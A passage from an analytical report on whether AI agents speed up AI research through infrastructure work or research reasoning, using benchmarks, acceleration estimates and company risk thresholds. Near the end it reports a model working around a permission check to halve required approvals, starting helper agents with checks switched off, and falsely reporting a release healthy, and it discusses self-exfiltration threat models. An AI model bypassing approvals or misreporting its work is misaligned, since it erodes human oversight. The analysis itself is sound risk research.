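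Station also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a silent fault that people had missed for months. Agents are supposed to be weak at diagnosing faults of this kind.

Infrastructure work makes up more than half of this short list, and METR rated none of the four contributions as deep or as an invention. But most recent human records weren't inventions either. If a third of records are inventions, four records picked at random will include none about 20% of the time. Each of the four agents was built by a team specifically for this sort of work, and nobody has said how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

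### A contest without kernels

Another version of the speedrun removes almost all of the infrastructure work. It counts the training steps needed to reach the target loss instead of the seconds, so a faster kernel does not improve the score. Gains have to come from changes such as a better optimizer or learning-rate schedule, which makes this version a test of research with an exact score.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by agents using 18 leading models. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, cut this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the claimed human record of 2,600. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%.

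Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and doubled that by the end of its nearly nine-day run. METR's agents in July ran out of useful ideas much sooner. The two contests aren't directly comparable, because METR's agents started from a current record, while Prime Intellect's started from a program that people had already improved by 21%.

The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one poor result, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, retried failed ideas when the rest of the program changed, and removed changes that had stopped helping. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the random variation itself instead of trusting the figure in its instructions, which was slightly too large, whether on purpose or by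 accident. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

Designing experiments and interpreting noisy results are central to research reasoning, so this is good evidence that agents can improve at research when they have an exact score. However, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones.

Access to other people's ideas also seems to matter. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks with access to existing contributions. They made about 10,000 training runs, and both beat a human baseline of 2,990 steps. In the later test without internet access, GPT-5.5's best result was 3,234 steps, although it also had much less time.

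### Can AI4AI-Bench separate the two?

AI4AI-Bench seems at first to offer the comparison that the speedruns don't. It has ten tasks, each based on an existing research project with its own training method. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the method and can test its ideas with an approximate measure that takes little compute. The benchmark then runs the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model on a measure that the agent never saw.

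Chi and colleagues sorted the agents' changes into two groups. Changes to the run include the length of training, learning rate, choice of checkpoint and number of parameters to train. Changes to the learning procedure include the loss function, training signal, update rule and data. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only the run, and 122 changed the learning procedure, either alone or along with the run. On a scale where the original method scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1, submissions that changed only the run averaged 0.126 and the others averaged 0.226.

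The split is between adjusting an existing method and changing it, not between infrastructure work and research reasoning. Both groups are mostly research. Choosing a learning rate is research in this report's sense, even though Chi and colleagues count it as a change to the run. They also treat kernels and communication as a separate subject that the benchmark does not test.

The results still help explain why agents look weak at research. With little reasoning effort, only 8% of submissions changed how the model learns. At the highest setting, 64% did, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents may look weak partly because they don't attempt these more ambitious changes without enough reasoning effort. Stronger models also attempt them more often, so the higher scores of submissions with such changes don't prove that the changes caused the gain.

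A low score here doesn't show that an agent did worse than a person would have, because no people attempted the tasks and the top of the scale is often out of reach. The top score on one task would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a programming test. But the agents were unreliable even by a modest standard, since 124 of 290 attempts scored below the original method.

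One submission combined excellent infrastructure work with an ordinary research result. The task was to merge 72 image models into one by averaging their weights. The agent kept the models in GPU memory and cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. This let it compare many ways of choosing the weights, but faster experiments help only if a better method exists and the agent thinks to try it. No submission to that task raised accuracy above 70.1%, compared with 68.6% for the original method.

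### Three explanations

These results have at least three possible explanations. Agents may be better at infrastructure work than at research reasoning in general. The important difference may instead be whether an agent can check its work. Or agents may be so much better at kernel work than at diagnosis that comparing infrastructure work with research as a whole makes little sense.

It helps to separate the kind of work from the kind of feedback:

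| | Quick, exact feedback | Slow or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure work | Agents sometimes write faster kernels than production software uses | Anthropic's best internal model found about 63% of root causes on CoBench |
| Research reasoning | Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record in training steps | Mythos 5.1 was below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA |

The four results use different measures, so they can be compared only roughly. The agents perform near or above the level of skilled people in both cells on the left of the table, and below it in at least one of the cells on the right. CoBench has no measured human baseline, but 63% is well short of Anthropic's 85% mark. The agents' performance seems to depend more on the kind of feedback they get than on the kind of work they do.

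The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a demanding test of that conclusion. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude on 20 November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This result would be very hard to explain if agents were simply better at engineering than at reasoning. Exact feedback explains it much more easily, because an agent working in Lean can find out at once whether a step is valid.

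Lean cannot check whether a valid step leads anywhere useful, so somebody had to pick a promising approach from among many that were sound but pointless. Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The choice of direction was therefore partly human, but the proof suggests that exact feedback on small steps can support good judgement over a very long problem. It is less informative about AI research, where researchers don't start with a famous question that has a definite answer. An improvement to a small model may also disappear when a company trains a large one, whereas a checked proof stays correct.

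Exact feedback is not always enough. In Together AI's test of multi-GPU code, feedback helped much less with errors in communication order than with syntax errors. Many AI4AI-Bench agents made the training method worse even though they could consult a measure freely. That measure only approximated the final score, and the four-hour limit left time for few long experiments. The time and compute needed to get feedback, and how closely the feedback matches the real goal, probably matter as much as whether a score exists.

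Automation of infrastructure work is uneven, and the split between kernels and diagnosis may not be the only one. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from its own work. The company's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, which puts research between the two kinds of infrastructure work. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general lead for infrastructure work, although the order could change if the tasks were better matched. The tasks probably differed in difficulty, and a "research task" at an AI company may include a lot of engineering.

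They also don't fit a simple rule about feedback, because programmers can test inference code. Testing each part of a complex program separately can miss failures in how the parts work together. The agents' kernels had this problem when Oliaro and colleagues put them into complete models.

OpenAI divides the work in a way that fits the checkability account better. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division falls within research itself, between carrying out defined tasks and deciding which tasks are worthwhile.

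Of the three accounts, the one in which infrastructure work is being automated faster overall has the least support. Feedback speed explains more of the results. It also explains much of why agents do better on some infrastructure tasks than others, since a kernel can be timed in seconds while a proposed root cause may take days to confirm. A better test would give the same agents infrastructure and research tasks that take people equally long, and include tasks with quick and slow feedback in both groups.

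### Were the models trained for the tests?

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had specifically optimised its models for tasks like Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. If so, part of Mythos 5.1's lead on the speedrun over Sunlight comes from that optimisation, and the model might do less well on an unfamiliar task that is just as easy to check.

Companies can easily train models on such tasks, and they have a strong financial reason to, since cheaper training saves a lot of money. Some companies also use similar tasks as internal tests. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI reported results on the original NanoGPT speedrun for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Chi and colleagues designed their scoring partly so that other researchers could use AI4AI-Bench to train agents, and a benchmark used this way soon stops testing models on unfamiliar tasks.

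The resulting gains may not spread to every checkable task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress and found no acceleration on one, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such setups. There are other possible explanations, but the result shows that an automatic score doesn't guarantee fast progress.

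The objection weakens the speedrun as evidence of general skill. It is less of a problem for the view that feedback matters, which predicts fast progress on checkable work partly because such work is easy to train on. But it does change the forecast, because if practice on a type of task drives most of the gain, progress will follow whatever companies turn into training tasks. They could build practice tasks for diagnosis by planting faults in small clusters and scoring whether an agent finds them, and diagnosis might then improve quickly. Building thousands of practice tasks that reward choosing a good research direction would be much harder, because the right answer may take months to emerge and experts may disagree about it.

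Private tests keep their problems out of public training data, but a company can still train on similar ones. An outsider could learn more by writing new infrastructure and research reasoning tasks after a model's release and comparing how much its performance drops on each kind.

### Falling pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

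If agents contributed to this change, it would be useful to know whether they did so through infrastructure work or research. The loss cannot show this, because it depends on the combined effect of several things. As a rough approximation, it falls as a run's effective compute rises:

$$C_{\text{effective}} = G \times P \times t \times U \times A$$

*G* is the number of GPUs, *P* is the peak speed of each one, and *t* is the length of the run. *U* is the share of the GPUs' capacity that goes into the finished model, and *A* measures how much the training method achieves with a given amount of computing. Infrastructure work mainly raises *U*, and research mainly raises *A*. For Beam, *U* was about a seventh. Doubling *U*, using a method that needs half as much computing, or buying twice as many GPUs would each double the effective compute, and all three could produce the same fall in loss.

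The two kinds of work also help each other. Faster training code lets researchers run more experiments, so an infrastructure improvement an agent makes in January might lead to a better architecture in June. So even a company that knew *U* and *A* for every model couldn't simply credit the whole rise in *A* to research reasoning.

The change may also have had little to do with agents. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problems. In this account, two years of ordinary human research came together in a new model around March 2026, and the company had spare computing power to train larger models soon afterwards. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to explain the change better. The timing fits METR's data. The problems could have been infrastructure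 faults, research mistakes or both.

Pretraining loss also does not cover everything that agents might improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. An agent that made this later stage twice as efficient would leave the pretraining loss unchanged.

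Estimates of overall acceleration have a similar limitation. According to Newsroom America, METR's assessment of Anthropic includes the claim that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. A doubling could come from a large gain in engineering and almost none in research judgement, or from moderate gains in both. Most of the key evidence is redacted, so readers can't distinguish between these possibilities.

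## What does skill at this work change about the risks from AI?

Skill at infrastructure work adds to two risks, but it is not enough for either alone. It speeds up AI research, probably by less than a factor of two if nothing else gets faster. It also removes one of several reasons why AI systems need people to keep them running. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set thresholds for the acceleration of AI research, and outside researchers dispute Anthropic's finding that it has not crossed its threshold.

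### How much faster does research get?

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic warned that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries, even if humans controlled it. It also warned that the AI systems doing the research could start a catastrophe if they had dangerous goals.

Suppose infrastructure work takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and agents make that part five times as fast. Amdahl's law applies to projects as well as to training steps:

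$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/5} \approx 1.47 \qquad\qquad \text{upper limit} = \frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.67$$

Assuming infrastructure work takes 40% of a project's time, agents that do this work five times as fast would make the whole project go about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant infrastructure work would not raise that speedup above 1.7. If the share were 20%, the same agents would give a speedup of 1.19, and if it were 60%, they would give 1.92.

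How much a company gains depends on what its engineers do next. Say 60 people do research and 40 do infrastructure work. Once agents make the engineers five times as productive, eight of them can do what 40 did before. If the other 32 can't do anything else useful, research goes no faster. To get the full 1.47-fold gain, the company has to move engineers into research until about 88 people do research and 12 do infrastructure work, and the engineers who move have to be as good at research as the people they join.

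The upper limit of 1.67 could also be too low. It applies only if every project needs the two kinds of work in a fixed proportion, but when engineering is fast, a researcher might run ten experiments instead of spending a week choosing one. If the two kinds of work can replace each other to a moderate degree, a standard formula from economics gives a speedup of 5 to the power 0.4, or 1.9, and sets no upper limit.

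Research also needs computing power for experiments, which pulls the estimate back down. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress depends on labour *L* and experiment compute *C*:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

With the same number of GPUs, a labour speedup of 1.47 makes software progress only 1.24 times as fast. But infrastructure work can also improve utilisation, which allows more experiments on the same GPUs. If agents could give all of a company's experiments the 1.28-fold speedup that Fan and colleagues' agent achieved on one large model, this would raise the speed of progress to about 1.38 times. If the company's code were already as well tuned as the NanoGPT speedrun's, a 1.5% saving would add less than 1% to the speed of progress.

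Running more experiments helps only if someone picks good ones, and METR still rated Mythos 5.1 below expert level on research judgement. Together, these estimates suggest that automating infrastructure work alone would speed up research by roughly 20% to 90%. That would matter a great deal in a competitive industry, but it is far short of an AI system that improves itself without help.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

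Measured progress at Anthropic has been faster than that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment, which included about 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

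Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows as before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

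There is some reason to doubt those self-reports. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview in the spring, they reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, but the company estimated the effect on overall progress at less than twofold. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gain.

Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The objection makes a big difference to what one should conclude about infrastructure work. The table uses Greenblatt's formula and the invented company in which infrastructure work is 40% of the labour and has become five times as fast:

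| For software progress to double | Labour speedup needed | Speedup needed in the other 60% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| With the same experiment compute | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| With experiment compute growing as fast as labour | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In both cases, infrastructure work alone is not enough to explain the acceleration. If compute did not grow, AI must already be helping a lot with the rest of research, but if compute did grow, modest help would be enough. METR is confident that growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point is about compute for experiments.

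According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That weakens the claim that compute or judgement will soon stop the acceleration. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where judgement matters least.

### Running without human operators

The second argument is that AI systems with this skill could weaken human control. People who keep a training run going can notice that something is wrong, refuse to continue, or switch the machines off. There are fewer chances for this when an AI system needs fewer of those people. The same is true of the people who serve finished models to users.

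A system needs more than skill to do without people:

| Requirement | For a model working inside its company | For a copy that has escaped | Do the evaluations measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at building, running and repairing the system | Has to have it | Has to have it | Yes, in part |
| Access to machines and passwords | The company grants it | It must rent or steal them | No, the harness grants it |
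| Money for computing and power | The company pays | It must earn or steal it | No, the tester sets a budget |
| Hardware repair | Data-centre staff do it | The machines' owner does it | No |
| Permission to act without approval | The company's rules decide | It may ignore rules, but the owner can cut it off | Rarely |

The evidence on skill does not show that agents can run training unattended. People had to repair two failures in the reinforcement-learning stage of Beam's training, and the best agent in the SREGym repair tests succeeded 79% of the time. If an agent with that success rate had one attempt at repairing each failure, it would get through the whole stage 62% of the time, and through ten such stages less than 1% of the time. An agent that could keep trying would do better, unless one of its repairs made things worse.

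Broken hardware would take longer to stop the system. Meta's large job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and at that rate 2,000 servers would have four to five a day. If one in five interruptions required a new part, the cluster would lose about one server a day, and 100 spares would last more than three months. Serving could continue for longer than training because each copy of a model runs on its own small set of GPUs, so a fault stops only that copy, while a fault in training can stop the whole job.

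Companies are already relaxing limits on what models are permitted to do. By February 2026, Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 in research, model training and security, both with and without human operators. Anthropic considered serious harm very unlikely if people closely reviewed a model's work and the model was unreliable at complex tasks. It considered harm highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with as little oversight as senior staff receive. One route to harm that the company analyses is "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems and runs on its own.

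Some of the best evidence about whether models stay within their permissions comes from everyday use. Anthropic examined 886 internal uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In one, an employee asked the model to help merge a code change that needed two human approvals because an agent had written it. The model had earlier saved a note telling itself to list the employee as the author, which would reduce the requirement to one approval. It tried to do this, but a permission check blocked it. Anthropic counted nine cases in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping.

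Another case shows a lack of skill. An engineer asked Mythos 5 to monitor a new software release, but would have been better off monitoring it personally. The model reported that the release was healthy after checking for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors of another type built up. When it investigated, it underestimated the size of the incident by a factor of 20.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These and other workarounds made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Good infrastructure engineers get past obstacles, and an agent with that skill can weaken human control without any hostile goal if it treats an approval step as another fault to repair.

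The argument about human operators is therefore weak as a claim about what agents can do today, but stronger as a claim about what their skill leads to. Companies give reliable agents more access and require fewer approvals, so progress on the one requirement that evaluations measure tends to make the others easier to meet.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy treats automated AI research as a serious risk if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. CoBench's 85% mark is for this condition. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation. Cotra explains that in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, this means that progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and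 that automation is a plausible cause.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research with Opus 4.6 as very low. METR reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it. The staff survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and the way its questions were asked made calibrated replies unlikely. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, mainly because its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

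METR's other criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Agents that do only infrastructure work would never meet the first condition, because they can't replace the research staff, but according to the bottleneck calculation they could still make research 50% faster.

In June and September, Anthropic found that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 met either condition, based partly on scores from its general capabilities index. Mythos Preview had scored well above the earlier trend in April, and later models stayed about the same distance above it. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upward once and was not getting steeper.

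METR's finding rests partly on the same index, but a one-time jump and a faster trend can look identical for a year. For example, an index that normally rises 10 points a year might gain 20 in one year. The next year it would gain 10 if the extra points were a one-time jump, or 20 if the rate had doubled. Only results from later models can show which happened, and Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators would be slow to reveal a recent acceleration.

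Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that the speedup was below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a threshold at exactly 2 implies more precision than the estimates have.

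In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. A few days after the filing, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold did not apply. Mowshowitz disputes that decision because METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9.

OpenAI's corresponding category is AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" requires either a superhuman research agent or progress that takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

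Skill at infrastructure work matters more directly for OpenAI's lower level, because a good research engineer spends much of the day on such work. Anthropic has no equivalent level between ordinary usefulness and a doubling of progress. Its acceleration condition would apply much earlier than OpenAI's upper level, which requires a fivefold speedup.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic also restricts how much its public models help other companies with this work. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, disclosed that the model would give less effective help with frontier model development, such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still respond, but that Anthropic would not tell users it had limited the help. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about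 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic said it worried that the model would speed up developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The company also has a commercial interest in the restriction, and its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

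The silent limits lasted about two days. Anthropic apologised and made them visible, as Willison (2026) noted on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests now went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had opted in to the same fallback.

So the secret version of the limit on model development no longer applies. It is less clear whether the visible version still applies to the newest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but this does not settle the question.

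Undisclosed limits are the worst kind for outside evaluators, because they can't tell whether a model that writes poor distributed-training code lacks the skill or has been held back by the company. Such a limit would also distort comparisons between infrastructure work and general research, because it would lower scores only on the former.

A visible limit is manageable if evaluators record which model answered each request. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the filter flags 30 of them. Fable solves 80% of the other 70, and Opus solves half of the flagged ones:

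| Treatment of the 30 flagged tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 56% |
| Answered by Opus | 71% |
| Left out | 80% |

None of these is Fable's real score on the full test. The flagged tasks are the closest to frontier training and may well be the hardest, so leaving them out may be less fair than it looks. Evaluators should publish the number of flagged tasks along with the score.

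The filter doesn't block all work on training language models, since Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's contest to reduce training steps. But to test the model on tasks that resemble a frontier company's work, outsiders may need an unrestricted version, which only its developer can provide. In that case, public tests are least reliable for the infrastructure skills that Anthropic considers most likely to speed up its competitors.
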